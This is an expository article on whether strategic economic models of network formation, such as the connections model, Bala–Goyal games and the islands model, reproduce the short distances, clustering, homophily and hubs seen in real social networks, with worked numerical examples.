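# Which features of real social networks do strategic models reproduce? Triangles, homophily and hubs

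## What is observed in social networks, and what counts as an equilibrium network

A social network is a set of people and the relationships among them, such as friendships, working contacts and who asks whom for advice. Sociologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists all study these networks, partly because job news, favours and rumours travel along them. In *Network Formation*, Jackson divides models of how networks arise into two classes. Random models treat each link as the outcome of chance, while strategic models, which come from economics, treat links as choices. In strategic models, people weigh the benefits of a relationship against its drawbacks, and the modeller asks which networks nobody would want to change. Judging whether such networks resemble real ones requires a list of real networks' features and an exact definition of "nobody would want to change".

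In a social network, the nodes are people and the links are the relationships between them. A person's degree is the number of links they have. Friendship links run both ways, but following someone on Twitter creates a one-way link, and a person's in-degree is the number of one-way links they receive. The distance between two people is the number of links on the shortest path between them, and the diameter of a network is the largest distance between any two people connected by a path.

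### Short distances and closed triangles

Distances between people are short even in enormous social networks. Samoylenko, Aleja and colleagues (2022), in *Why are there six degrees of separation in a social network?*, cite average paths of 6 links among 240 million users of Microsoft Messenger, 4.74 among the 721 million people on Facebook in 2011, and 3.4 between random pairs on Twitter. Chance alone explains most of this. Someone with 100 acquaintances, each of whom has 100 more, reaches 10,000 people in two steps and a hundred million in four, provided the acquaintances do not overlap.

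In practice they overlap a great deal. Two people with a common contact tend to know each other, a tendency called triangle closure, and there are two common ways to measure it. Average clustering starts from each person $i$. If $i$ has degree $d_i$, there are $d_i(d_i-1)/2$ pairs of contacts; let $T_i$ be the number of those pairs who know each other. Then

$$C_i = \frac{2T_i}{d_i(d_i-1)}, \qquad C_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i .$$

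Someone with fewer than two contacts has no pairs to check, and Bilò, Friedrich and colleagues (2020), in *Selfish Creation of Social Networks*, count such a person as zero. Total clustering pools the whole network instead. A connected triple is a person together with two of their contacts, and each triangle contains three of them, so

$$C_{\text{total}} = \frac{3 \times \text{number of triangles}}{\text{number of connected triples}} .$$

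In a network of five people, A knows B, C, D and E, B and C know each other, and so do D and E. Two of the six pairs of A's contacts know each other, so A's clustering is 1/3. Each of the others has only one pair of contacts, who know each other, so their clustering is 1. Average clustering is therefore (1/3 + 4)/5, or about 0.87. Total clustering is the share of connected triples that belong to triangles. There are ten connected triples (six centred on A and one on each of the others), and six of them belong to the two triangles, three in each triangle, so total clustering is 6/10 = 0.6. The gap widens as A gains more such pairs of contacts. With a hundred pairs, average clustering is above 0.99 and total clustering is about 0.015. A report of "high clustering" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

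One benchmark is *Social circles*, a Facebook sample of 4,039 people and 88,234 friendships from the Stanford Network Analysis Project (SNAP). NetworkX's *Facebook Network Analysis* reports an average degree of 43.7, a mean distance of 3.7, a diameter of 8 and average clustering of 0.606 for this sample. If every pair of people had the same chance of a link, two contacts of one person would be no more likely to know each other than any other two people. Clustering would then equal the average degree divided by the number of people, as the review *Models of the Small World* states for random networks. For this sample, that is 43.7/4,039, or about 0.011, and the observed clustering is more than fifty times as high.

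SNAP built this sample by merging the friend lists of ten people, though, and that method tends to pick up triangles. *A Walk in Facebook* (2009), which uses a uniform sample of users, puts average clustering at only 0.16. *Centrality in Modular Networks* (2018) lists 0.443 for the Facebook friendships of 620 people at Caltech. The level of clustering therefore depends heavily on whom one samples and how, but it is far above chance in each case. With the 2011 figures of 721 million users and 69 billion friendships, the chance level for Facebook as a whole would be below one in a million.

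### Groups

People also link disproportionately to others like themselves, in age, race, religion or occupation. This is homophily, and researchers have measured it closely in US schools. A raw count of same-group friendships is a poor measure, since a group that makes up 90% of a school would have mostly same-group friends even if everyone chose at random. Coleman's index of inbreeding homophily corrects for size:

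$$\frac{H - w}{1 - w},$$

where $H$ is the share of a group's ties that stay inside the group and $w$ is the group's share of the population. A group with 40% of the students and 70% of its friendships inside scores (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5, halfway between no bias and complete separation. The index is silent on the cause. Students may value same-group friends more (preference bias), or they may simply meet their own group more often than its share of those available (meeting bias).

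Communities, which are sets of people with many links to each other and few to outsiders, are a related but separate regularity. They need not follow any visible trait, so a network can have communities without homophily if each one is mixed. Homophily can also occur without distinct communities, for example when people link mostly to others close to their own age.

### Unequal degrees, and how firm the power law is

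Some people have far more links than others. In the Facebook sample, the median is about 25 friends and the maximum is 1,045. Part of this difference is again an artefact, since the five best-connected people are all among the ten whose friend lists went into the data. The sixth has 294 friends. But *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (2011), a study of the entire site, also found hubs and a skewed distribution with a large variance.

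The inequality can be even greater where information flows one way. In surveys of influencers, a few people supply opinions and news to many. Two idealised networks represent this pattern. In a star, one hub is linked to everyone else and there are no other links. In a core–periphery network, a few hubs are linked to one another and to everyone else, and the others are linked only to the hubs.

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few people have far more links than average. A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the share of people with $k$ links is proportional to $k^{-\gamma}$, so each doubling of $k$ cuts the share by the same factor. Network scientists call networks with this distribution scale-free, and for years many of them thought the pattern was nearly universal.

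Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested this on 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, information and social life. For each one they fitted a power law to the upper tail of the degrees, checked whether the fit was statistically plausible, and compared it with four alternative curves. The procedure favoured power laws, because it used only the stretch of tail on which the power law fitted best. Even so, 49% of the data sets showed no evidence of scale-free structure, direct or indirect, only 4% met the strictest criteria, and social networks were at best weakly scale-free. The log-normal, a heavy-tailed curve in which the logarithm of degree follows a bell shape, fitted better than the power law in 48% of the data sets and worse in 12%.

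Albert-László Barabási, who with Réka Albert had made scale-free networks famous, called the central claim "deceptively simple" in a response to the preprint, reposted by Complexity Digest as *Love is All You Need* (2018). Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) raise a more useful objection, about the definition, in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*. They argue that nobody should expect real data to follow a pure power law. They require only that the far tail behave like one, and conclude that scale-free networks are "definitely not as rare" as the strict test implies. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thought that some changes in terminology would resolve much of the disagreement.

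The debate over scale-free networks continues. *Scale-freeness under node removal* (2026) uses a different test, which removes a fraction of the nodes, checks whether the rescaled degree curves still fall on top of one another, and classifies networks as not, weakly or strongly scale-free. In the most recent contribution, *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, Wang (2026) refitted 3,440 degree sequences from the collection that Broido and Clauset had used. For 10.6% of them, two standard fitting methods gave estimates of $\gamma$ on opposite sides of 3, the boundary that determines whether the variance of degree is finite in the limit. This property is what makes scale-free networks theoretically interesting. For one network of scientific co-authors, the estimate of $\gamma$ was about 4 or about 7, depending on how much of the tail the search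 could consider. Wang also shows that a standard model built to generate power laws departs from the pure form at every finite degree, which lends some support to the looser definition.

It is well established that degrees in friendship networks are very unequal, but not that they follow an exact power law. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* judged a pure power law inappropriate for Facebook, and Jackson puts most social networks somewhere between a power law and the much more even degrees of a random network. Generating a perfect power law therefore does not by itself make a strategic model more realistic.

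### Mechanical models

Two well-known random models each reproduce part of the list. Watts and Strogatz start with people on a ring, each linked to their nearest neighbours, and then rewire a few links to random destinations. The links between neighbours form triangles, and the rewired links create shortcuts. In preferential attachment, which Barabási and Albert made popular, newcomers arrive one at a time and link to existing members with probability proportional to each member's degree, so well-connected members gain links faster than others.

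*Scale-free networks*, a chapter of Green Tea Press' textbook *Think Complexity*, fits both to the same Facebook sample. The figures for the random network, and the clustering and distance figures for the rewired network, come from *WS Models*, Runestone Academy's online version of the same material.

| Network (about 4,039 people, average degree about 44) | Average clustering | Mean distance | Standard deviation of degree |
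|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook sample | 0.61 | 3.7 | 52.4 |
| Ring, no rewiring | 0.7 | 46 | 0 |
| Ring, 5% of links rewired | 0.63 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random network | 0.011 | 2.6 | – |
| Preferential attachment | 0.037 | 2.5 | 40.9 |

In the Watts–Strogatz model, rewiring 5% of the links reduces the mean distance from 46 to 3.2 and leaves most of the triangles in place, but everyone ends up with between 38 and 50 friends. Preferential attachment comes close to the observed spread of degrees but produces almost no clustering. Later hybrid models match both features better. None of these models gives people a reason to form links, since nobody in Watts–Strogatz wants a distant friend and a newcomer in preferential attachment gains nothing by choosing a popular contact. The models therefore cannot be used to work out what would happen if links became harder to maintain, or whether people would be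 better off in another network.

### Utility, Nash equilibrium and pairwise stability

A strategic model begins with a utility function $u_i(g)$, which gives the benefits that person $i$ draws from each possible network $g$ minus the costs of $i$'s links. The benefits can depend on links between other people. For example, a friend's new friend may be useful to me, or may take up my friend's time.

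The standard equilibrium in game theory is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. It is strict if every such change makes the person worse off. Nash equilibrium works well when one person can create a link alone, as in following an account, but badly for friendship, which both people must agree to. Suppose everyone announces whom they are willing to befriend, and a link forms when two people name each other. If nobody names anybody, no one person can gain by naming someone, so the empty network is always a Nash equilibrium, however much people would enjoy each other's company.

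Jackson and Wolinsky proposed pairwise stability in 1996 to deal with this. Write $g-ij$ for the network without the link between $i$ and $j$, and $g+ij$ for the network with it added. Then $g$ is pairwise stable if

- for every link $ij$ in $g$, $u_i(g) \ge u_i(g-ij)$ and $u_j(g) \ge u_j(g-ij)$;
- for every missing link $ij$, if $u_i(g+ij) > u_i(g)$ then $u_j(g+ij) < u_j(g)$.

In words, nobody gains by dropping one of their links, and no unlinked pair could add a link that helps one and does not hurt the other. (Bilò and colleagues use a slightly weaker second condition, under which a missing link upsets the network only if both people strictly gain.)

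Nash equilibrium and pairwise stability differ even in networks of three people. Suppose each friendship gives both friends a benefit of 3 and takes effort worth 2 from each. Nobody wants to drop a friend, and nobody can add one alone, so all eight networks that three people can form are Nash equilibria. Only the triangle is pairwise stable, because in each of the other seven some unlinked pair would both gain by linking.

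A network can also be pairwise stable without being a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the three can meet only at a club, where anyone with at least one friend pays a fee of 3, and each friend is worth 1. In the triangle everyone's utility is 2 − 3 = −1. Dropping one friend lowers it to −2, so nobody drops just one, and the triangle is pairwise stable. But dropping both friends and leaving the club raises utility to 0, so the triangle is not a Nash equilibrium. Pairwise stability doesn't rule out the triangle because it considers only one link at a time. Jackson calls it a fairly permissive concept for that reason, and several later refinements allow people to change more than one link at once.

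### Four senses of "reproduce"

The club has a second pairwise stable network, the empty one, because a first friendship would leave both people at −2. Whether the club model reproduces triangles therefore depends on the standard applied, and the literature uses at least four.

1. **In some equilibrium.** At least one equilibrium network has the feature. The club model passes, thanks to the triangle.
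2. **In every equilibrium.** No equilibrium lacks it. The club model fails because of the empty network. The first example, with friendships worth 3 and costing 2, passes if equilibrium means pairwise stability and fails if it means Nash equilibrium.
3. **By a stated process of play.** People start from a given network, revise their links by a given rule, and end up with the feature. Three strangers at the club who add links one at a time never reach the triangle, although it is stable once it exists.
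4. **In data.** A model with parameters estimated from a real network generates networks that match it on the feature.

Matching a single feature can be easy, even under the fourth standard, which sounds like the most demanding. Broido and Clauset point out that the shape of a degree distribution is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it, since different mechanisms can produce the same shape.

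A feature can also enter by assumption, in which case the players' choices don't explain it. The study of six degrees by Samoylenko and colleagues has both derived and assumed features. In their model, people pay for links to lie on short paths between others. They prove that in any Nash equilibrium everyone is within three steps of one well-connected person, so no two people are more than six steps apart. They also report that their model is compatible with clustering and power-law degrees, but this rests on simulations that started from networks with power-law degrees and average clustering of about 0.5. Play lowered the clustering to about 0.42 and left the degrees much as they were. Players in these simulations could add links but not drop them, so the final networks need not be Nash equilibria, as Samoylenko and colleagues acknowledge.

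## The connections model: short distances and a star, but no triangles

The model that Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, presented alongside pairwise stability is still the usual starting point for strategic theories. They call it the connections model. Friends pass on news and favours, friends of friends do so too but less reliably, and people pay only for their own friendships. In the symmetric version, where everyone has the same costs and benefits, person $i$'s utility in network $g$ is

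$$u_i(g) = \sum_{j \neq i} \delta^{\,t_{ij}} - c\,d_i ,$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the number of links on the shortest path between $i$ and $j$, $d_i$ is $i$'s degree, and $c$ is what a link costs each of the two people it joins. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets the decay. With $\delta = 0.5$, a friend is worth 0.5, a friend's friend 0.25, and someone three steps away 0.125. People with no path to $i$ add nothing.

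Most of the results depend on whether two people who already have a common friend gain enough from a direct link to justify its cost. The link raises what each gets from the other from $\delta^2$ to $\delta$. When $\delta = 0.5$ the gain is 0.25, so the link is worth forming if it costs less than that. Jackson and Wolinsky worked out which networks are efficient, meaning that they have the highest total utility, and compared them with the pairwise stable ones. For ten people and $\delta = 0.5$, the ranges of link cost are as follows.

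| Cost $c$ of a link | Efficient network | Pairwise stable networks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Complete | Complete only |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Star | Star, and others |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Star | Empty; at some costs also networks in which everyone with a link has at least two |
| Above 1.5 | Empty | Empty only |

In general the three boundaries are $\delta - \delta^2$, $\delta$ and $\delta + \frac{n-2}{2}\delta^2$, and only the last depends on the number of people $n$.

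When a link costs each person less than 0.25, everyone links to everyone, because any missing link would bring both people at least 0.25. Clustering and diameter are then both 1, which is not true of any large social network.

At $c = 0.3$ the star is stable. There are only three kinds of single-link change to check.

- The hub drops a follower. This saves 0.3 and loses 0.5.
- A follower drops the hub. This saves 0.3 and loses all of the follower's benefits, which come to 0.5 + 8 × 0.25 = 2.5.
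- Two followers link to each other. Each gains 0.25 and pays 0.3.

In the star, nobody is more than two steps from anyone else, and clustering is zero by either formula because no two followers know each other. The hub does worse than its followers, with a utility of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 against their 2.2. Once $c$ passes 0.5, the hub loses utility on every link and drops them all, even though the star still gives the highest total utility.

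Some networks are still stable above that point, but nobody in them has just one link. Five people in a circle are stable at $c = 0.55$, since anyone who dropped a link would lose 0.5625 in benefits. Jackson and Wolinsky give an example with sixteen people and eighteen links arranged along the edges of a tetrahedron, with $\delta = 0.9$ and $c = 1$. Neither network contains a triangle.

### Other stable networks at the same cost

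When $c$ is below $\delta$, every stable network has short distances. Two people $t$ steps apart would each gain at least $\delta - \delta^t by linking, so a network is not stable if that gain exceeds $c$. The maximum distance is therefore two steps at $c = 0.3$ and four at $c = 0.45$, however large the population.

The hub is a much weaker prediction. Jackson and Wolinsky note that with four people the star is never the only stable network in its cost range; at $c = 0.3$ a circle is stable too. With 100 people, a complete bipartite network is also stable at that cost. It has two halves of 50, and everyone is linked to everyone in the other half. Dropping a link turns a direct contact into one three steps away, which loses 0.375, more than the 0.3 saved. Adding a link within a half gains only 0.25, less than the link costs. This network has 2,500 links where the star has 99, and everyone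 has the same degree.

Triangles can also survive at this cost, although the star has none. One example is a network with a core of 50 people who are all friends with each other. Each has one outside partner, and all 50 partners are linked to a single coordinator. Everyone is within two steps of everyone else, so no new link is worth its cost of 0.3. A core member who dropped another would lose 0.25 on that friend and 0.125 on the friend's partner, who would then be three steps away. The total loss of 0.375 is more than the 0.3 saved, so the link stays, and the remaining links are worth even more. Average clustering in this network is about 0.48.

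So the connections model allows high clustering in some equilibrium, but it gives people no reason to close triangles. A common friend can only lower the value of a direct link between two people, because they can already reach each other through that friend. The core members keep their links to each other because each is the best route to somebody else, and they would drop a friend who wasn't. The usual way to produce triangles is to make some links cost less than $\delta - \delta^2$, as the islands model does for people who live near each other.

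Jackson and Wolinsky's paper contains a second model, in which triangles are almost unavoidable. In this co-author model, researchers divide their time equally among joint projects, so a researcher is worse off, not better off, when a partner has other partners. Every pairwise stable network then splits into groups in which everyone works with everyone, which creates triangles but leaves no paths between groups. Each group's size is at least the square of the next largest group's, for example 26, 5 and 2. Actual co-authorship networks are less clustered and more connected. *The Economics of Social Networks* (Jackson 2005) lists average clustering of 0.09 in biology and 0.45 in physics, with 92% and 85% of researchers in one connected component.

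### One-sided links and the redundant third side

Both of those models require consent to a link. Bala and Goyal (2000) drop that requirement in *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*. Whoever starts a link pays for it, and the other person need not agree, so the test of stability is Nash equilibrium. The simplest cases have no decay, so everyone a person can reach is worth the same at any distance.

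If information flows one way, only the person who forms a link learns from it. The strict Nash equilibria are then the empty network and the wheel, in which each person links to the next and the last links back to the first. Each person in the wheel reaches everyone through one link, and moving that link further round would cut off their access to the people skipped. But a wheel as large as the Facebook sample has a mean distance of about 2,020 steps, so without decay the model doesn't reproduce even short distances.

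If information flows both ways, a link benefits both people, whoever paid for it. The strict equilibria are now the empty network and a star whose centre pays for every link. Suppose Ann pays for a link to Bob, and Bob has another contact, Carol. Ann could link to Carol instead, reach Bob through her, and be exactly as well off, so the equilibrium isn't strict. In a strict equilibrium, therefore, anyone who receives a link has no other contact, so any links must form a star whose centre pays for them.

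With two-way flow and no decay, no equilibrium contains a triangle, whether or not it is strict. If Ann, Bob and Carol are all linked, whoever pays for the link between Ann and Bob can drop it, save $c$ and still reach the same people through Carol. The same argument rules out any closed loop, including when links need consent. With one-way flow, three people who pass information round in a loop each need their link. Such loops can occur in non-strict Nash equilibria, but strict equilibria have no triangles when the network has more than three people.

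Decay changes who bears the cost of links in the star. A follower who starts a link to the hub gets $\delta + (n-2)\delta^2$ for it, which is 2.5 with ten people and $\delta = 0.5$. Followers will therefore sustain the star at any cost up to 2.5, whereas a hub that must share the cost will do so only up to 0.5. This seems closer to how people follow an account online, where the popular account bears no cost for each new follower. *Core and periphery in networks* (Hojman and Szeidl, 2008) adds decreasing returns, so that each further contact is worth less than the last. Under its assumptions, the only equilibrium is again a star in which the followers bear the cost of the links, and the hub gets the highest payoff. None of these models requires anyone to gather the information, which is the task that gives hubs their role in the information-sharing model.

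### Network creation games

Computer scientists found similar networks with a different formula. In the network creation game that Alex Fabrikant and co-authors introduced in 2003, each person tries to minimize $\alpha$ times the number of links they start, plus the sum of their distances to everyone else. Anyone may use any link. When $\alpha$ is below 1, everyone links to everyone. When it is above 1, a star is an equilibrium, because a link between two people outside the center shortens only one distance for the person who starts it, by one step.

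In equilibrium, the diameter is at most about $2\sqrt{\alpha}$. If two people are $t$ steps apart, a direct link saves the buyer $t-1$ steps to the other person, $t-3$ to the person just before on the path, and so on, about $t^2/4$ in total. One of them would buy the link if that saving exceeded $\alpha$. Erik Demaine and co-authors tightened this bound in 2007, showing that the diameter stays below a constant when $\alpha$ is at most $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, and that for every $\alpha$ it grows more slowly than any power of $n$.

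High link costs also rule out triangles. Dropping a link from a loop adds fewer than $n$ steps to each of fewer than $n$ distances, so if the link cost $\alpha$ is above $n^2$, no player would keep such a link. Every equilibrium is then a tree, a connected network without loops. Later proofs lowered the threshold to roughly $3n$. Network creation games thus give good guarantees about distance, but over a wide range of link costs their equilibria have zero clustering.

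### Profiting from the gap between two contacts

In the connections model, the hub earns nothing for connecting other people. Sociologists have long argued that real intermediaries do profit. Ronald Burt calls the gap they exploit a structural hole, which separates two people who could benefit from each other but are not in touch. Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), in *Structural holes in social networks*, build this profit into the payoffs. Every connected pair produces a surplus of 1, which the two share equally with every essential intermediary, meaning anyone who lies on all the paths between them. An intermediary they can bypass gets nothing from that pair.

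In a star of ten people, the hub gets 1/2 from each of its 9 exchanges with followers and 1/3 from each of the 36 pairs of followers, a total of 16.5 before costs. Each follower gets 1/2 from exchanging with the hub and 1/3 from exchanging with each of the other 8 followers, or about 3.2 before costs. If two followers linked directly, each one's share of their joint surplus would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, so they stay apart if a link costs more than 1/6.

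Goyal and Vega-Redondo allow two people to change several links at once, which is a stricter test than pairwise stability. When the population is large, the star is the only non-empty equilibrium under this test. In a circle, nobody is essential and everyone is treated alike. It fails the test because two people on opposite sides can link to each other and drop one old link each, which turns the circle into a line with them in the middle. Their extra income from intermediation exceeds what they now owe to others.

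Their model also gives a motive for preferential attachment, which earlier appeared as a mechanical rule. A newcomer who links to the hub has fewer intermediaries to pay, and the hub accepts because it can charge for the newcomer's exchanges with everyone else. This result depends on one person being able to maintain links with everybody. In the 2005 version, a limit on the number of links produces several connected hubs, each with its own followers. *Topologies and Price of Stability of Complex Strategic Networks with Localized Payoffs* (Vallam, Subramanian and colleagues, 2012) summarises the outcome of the later published version as a cycle with no hub.

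In 2008, Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt modelled what happens when everyone tries to be a bridge. The people in their model look only at their own neighbourhood and prefer contacts who are not linked to each other. The typical stable outcome was a complete bipartite network with two halves of about equal size. In this network everyone bridges many unlinked pairs, nobody has an advantage, and there are no triangles.

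Vallam and colleagues use a payoff that makes the conflict with clustering explicit. In the notation used here it is

$$u_i = d_i(\delta - c) + d_i(1 - C_i)\,\delta^2 ,$$

where $C_i$ is the person's own clustering, so each closed triangle directly reduces the bridging income of all three people in it. They prove that complete bipartite networks are pairwise stable under many combinations of $\delta$ and $c$, and that the version with equal halves is often the efficient one. Under some combinations the complete network is stable as well, since cheap links can outweigh the lost income. Bridging motives may well describe brokers and ambitious managers. For ordinary friendship they push the models even further from the data.

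### Could people find their way to a star?

A star requires identical people to settle on the same hub. *A Dynamic Model of Network Formation* (Watts 2001) examines whether they would do so, starting with no links. Pairs meet at random, one pair at a time, and form a link if one person gains and the other does not lose. Anyone may also drop a link, and people consider only the immediate effect of their choices. When a link costs between $\delta - \delta^2$ and $\delta$, the star is stable and efficient, but the probability that the process ends in a star falls to zero as the population grows.

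An example with four people shows the difficulty. Let $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$, and suppose Ann and Bob meet first and link. Of the five pairs that have not yet met, Carol and Dan are the next to meet with probability 1/5, and they also link. If Bob then meets Carol, they link too, which makes a chain of Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan. Dan would now like a link to Bob, but Bob refuses because he already reaches Dan through Carol and would gain only 0.25 from a direct link, which is less than $c$. Ann and Dan are three steps apart, so when they meet they link and complete a circle, where the process stops.

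With probability 4/5, Ann or Bob meets a newcomer instead, and three people form a chain. The fourth person links to whichever of the three they meet first, and a star forms only if that is the person in the middle. The probability of a star is therefore 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15, or about 27%. Otherwise, the four end up in a circle. In a large population, many separate pairs and chains form before most people have met any potential hub.

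Bala and Goyal's process gives a more favourable result. People revise their links in response to the whole existing network, which quickly settles into a wheel, a star or something close to one. The difference comes from what people know. Bala and Goyal's assumption fits settings where someone can look up the best-connected person and link to them, so the star is more believable for public accounts than for friendships that start with chance meetings.

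*Anonymous Network Formation* (Arieli, Baumann and Hann-Caruthers, 2026) studies the extreme case of ignorance, in which people are strangers and can choose only how many links to start, not with whom. It keeps Bala and Goyal's payoffs, with two-way flow and decay. The equilibria that survive small mistakes are random networks. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$, each person in a large population links to about 20% of the others. At $c = 0.3$, each person links to roughly $\sqrt{n}$ others, or about 100 in a population of 10,000, which is just enough to put nearly everyone within two steps of each other. Distances are as short as in the star, but there is no hub. Two contacts of the same person are linked about 2% of the time, no more often than any other two people.

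## The islands model: tight groups joined by a few long links

The connections model guarantees triangles only when links cost less than $\delta - \delta^2$, and then everyone links to everyone. Letting costs differ can avoid this. Links to people nearby may cost little enough to close triangles, while links to distant people cost so much that they are worth having only if they give access to many new contacts.

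Gilles and Johnson (2000), in *Spatial social networks*, brought this idea into the connections model by making the cost of a link depend on how far apart two people are, geographically or socially. The clearest results come from Jackson and Rogers (2004), in *The Economics of Small Worlds*, who replace distances with islands. There are $K$ islands with $J$ people on each. A link costs each of its two people $c$ if they share an island and a larger amount $C$ if they don't. Benefits decay as before but stop beyond $D$ steps, where $D$ is at least 2:

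$$u_i(g) = \sum_{j \neq i:\; t_{ij} \le D} \delta^{\,t_{ij}} \;-\; \sum_{j:\; ij \in g} c_{ij} .$$

An island may be a village, but it may equally be a research field or a political camp.

Suppose that $c < \delta - \delta^2$ and $C < \delta + (J-1)\delta^2$. Jackson and Rogers prove that every pairwise stable network then has these properties, and so does every efficient one:

1. Everyone is linked to everyone else on their own island.
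2. The diameter is at most $D + 1$.
3. If $C$ also exceeds $\delta - \delta^3$, clustering is at least $(J-1)(J-2)/(J^2K^2)$, by either formula.

The first part follows from the low cost of links within an island. Two unlinked people on the same island get at most $\delta^2$ from each other. A link would raise that to $\delta$ and cost less than the gain of at least $\delta - \delta^2$, so both would want it.

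The second part concerns two people on different islands who are at least $D + 2$ steps apart. Each is linked to their whole island, so each is at least $D + 1$ steps from everyone on the other's island and gets nothing from any of them. A link would bring each of them $\delta$ from the other person and $\delta^2$ from each of that person's $J - 1$ neighbours, which together exceed $C$, so they would link. The argument also covers people with no path between them, so a stable network is always connected.

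The third part follows from counting pairs of a person's contacts. The contacts on their own island form $(J-1)(J-2)/2$ pairs, all of them linked. With $L$ contacts elsewhere, the person has $(J+L-1)(J+L-2)/2$ pairs in total, and at worst none of the additional pairs are linked. Dividing the first count by the second, setting $L$ to its maximum of $J(K-1)$, and rounding the denominator up gives the bound.

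### Ten people on each of five islands

Let $J = 10$, $K = 5$, $\delta = 0.5$, $D = 2$, $c = 0.2$ and $C = 1$. All the conditions hold, since $c$ is below 0.25 and $C$ lies between 0.375 and 2.75. No two people are more than three steps apart, and clustering is at least 72/2,500, or about 0.03.

That guarantee is weak because it is below the level of clustering expected by chance. In a population of 50, everyone has at least nine contacts, and a random network that dense would have clustering of about 0.18. The bound is below the chance level for any number and size of islands, provided each island is complete. It is so low because it allows for someone with 40 outside contacts, no two of whom know each other. But contacts from the same island always know each other, and nobody would choose to form 40 outside links.

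If each person had one outside link, they would have ten contacts, and at least 36 of the 45 pairs of contacts would know each other, so clustering would be at least 0.8. But such a network would not be stable at these costs. Its 25 outside links would be shared among ten pairs of islands, so some pair of islands would have at most two links between them. Two people, one from each of those islands, whose own outside links led elsewhere would each gain at least 2.25 from linking to each other, for a cost of 1.

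People therefore hold more outside links than that, but not enough to bring clustering close to 0.03. If someone has two outside contacts on the same island, each link is worth its cost only if it leads to at least three people on other islands whom that person couldn't otherwise reach within two steps. Checking the possible combinations shows that nobody's clustering can fall below 0.4 in this example. The cost of outside links keeps clustering high, whereas the theorem's bound uses only the fact that islands are complete. Jackson and Rogers similarly note that, in general, when $C$ is high enough to limit the number of outside links, the bound rises to roughly $(J/(J+K))^2$, which is 0.44 here.

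With only two islands, we can work out exactly how many long links form. The first link between them is worth 0.5 + 9 × 0.25 = 2.75 to each person who forms it. It also puts one person from the other island within two steps of everybody else, which lowers the value of the next link by 0.25. When $C = 1$, every stable network has seven or eight such links, each between a different pair of people. When $C = 2.5$, it has one or two. So long links are few only if their cost $C$ is high. Unlike the shortcuts in the Watts–Strogatz model, which come from random rewiring, these links form because a distant contact is valuable for being distant.

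The model guarantees short distances under weaker conditions than it guarantees triangles. If $c$ lies between $\delta - \delta^2$ and $\delta$, and $C$ is below $\delta + (J-1)\delta^D$, Jackson and Rogers show that the diameter is still at most $2D$. But islands no longer have to be complete, and a stable network doesn't have to contain any triangles.

### Costs that rise with distance

Jackson and Rogers credit the basic insight to earlier work by Nicolas Carayol and Pascale Roux. Carayol and Roux's *A strategic model of complex networks formation* (2006) places people at equal intervals around a circle, with no islands. The cost of a link is proportional to the number of places between the two people it joins, and benefits decay as in the connections model.

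With $\delta = 0.5$ and a cost of 0.05 per place, everyone links to the four nearest people on each side, since even the fourth link costs 0.2 and is worth at least 0.25. These links alone form the ring that Watts and Strogatz start from, with clustering of 0.64. On a large circle, however, the ring is not stable. A link to someone twenty places away costs 1 but would be worth at least 2.25, because it would bring that person's eight contacts within two steps.

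Carayol and Roux study which networks emerge over time. According to *Inefficiencies in a model of spatial networks formation with positive externalities* (Carayol, Roux and Yıldızoğlu, 2008), the process works much like the one in *A Dynamic Model of Network Formation*, except that people sometimes make mistakes, which become rarer with time. For a wide range of parameters, the simulated networks combine high clustering with short distances. The model reproduces these features in the third sense, through a stated process, while the islands theorem covers every equilibrium.

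Neither version produces hubs. Carayol and colleagues used a search algorithm to find the networks with the highest total utility on the circle. These had more links than the networks that emerged, and the additional links were concentrated on a few central people. Everyone would benefit from having such people, but nobody wants to bear the cost of being one. Carayol and Roux do get unequal degrees in *Knowledge flows and the geography of networks*, but these come from assuming that the cost of forming links varies from person to person.

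### The same costs without decay

Low link costs within groups are not enough to produce triangles. *Network formation with heterogeneous players* (Galeotti, Goyal and Kamphorst 2006) uses a cost structure that includes the islands as a special case, but the player who starts a link bears its cost, as in Bala and Goyal's model. Without decay, the strict equilibria contain no closed loops, and therefore no triangles, just as when all links cost the same. *On Social and Economic Networks* (Galeotti 2005) gives the full analysis.

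The groups can also disappear from the network. In an example with two groups of 50, links within a group cost less than links between groups, and both cost less than the value of reaching one more person. In the strict equilibrium, one member of the first group pays for links to the other 49, and members of the first group also pay for 50 links to the second group. The second group has no internal links, so its index of inbreeding homophily is −1, the lowest possible value for a group that makes up half the population. Reaching everyone at the lowest total cost would take 98 links within the groups and one between them.

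With a small amount of decay, the groups reappear. Each can form its own star, with one link joining the two, but there are still no triangles. When $\delta = 0.99$, closing a triangle adds a benefit of only about 0.01, so hardly any link would have a low enough cost. The islands model needs substantial decay as well as low-cost local links.

### Who holds the outside links?

In the islands model, anyone may end up with the links to other islands. In *Small world networks with segregation patterns and brokers*, Gallo (2009) objects that the model doesn't explain why particular people become brokers, who connect separate communities. He also calls its networks "overconnected", meaning they have short distances and many triangles mainly because they have so many links.

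Gallo keeps the two levels of cost but lets people differ in what they know about the network. In each community, one "cognizant" person knows the whole network. The others, whom he calls "ignorant", see only links that involve a member of their own community and assume that no other links exist. People value the network as they perceive it. A network is in equilibrium if it is pairwise stable and nobody gains by dropping several links at once.

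Gallo's assumptions change the outcome of the five-island example. An ignorant person sees an outsider as someone with no useful friends, so they value the link at 0.5 at most and refuse it because it costs 1. Each of the five cognizant people values a link to another cognizant person at 2.5 or more, so all five link to one another. The resulting network is the only equilibrium, with ten links between islands, a diameter of 3 and average clustering of about 0.95. It would not be stable if everyone knew the whole network, because any two ignorant people on different islands would see that a link was worth 2.5 to each of them.

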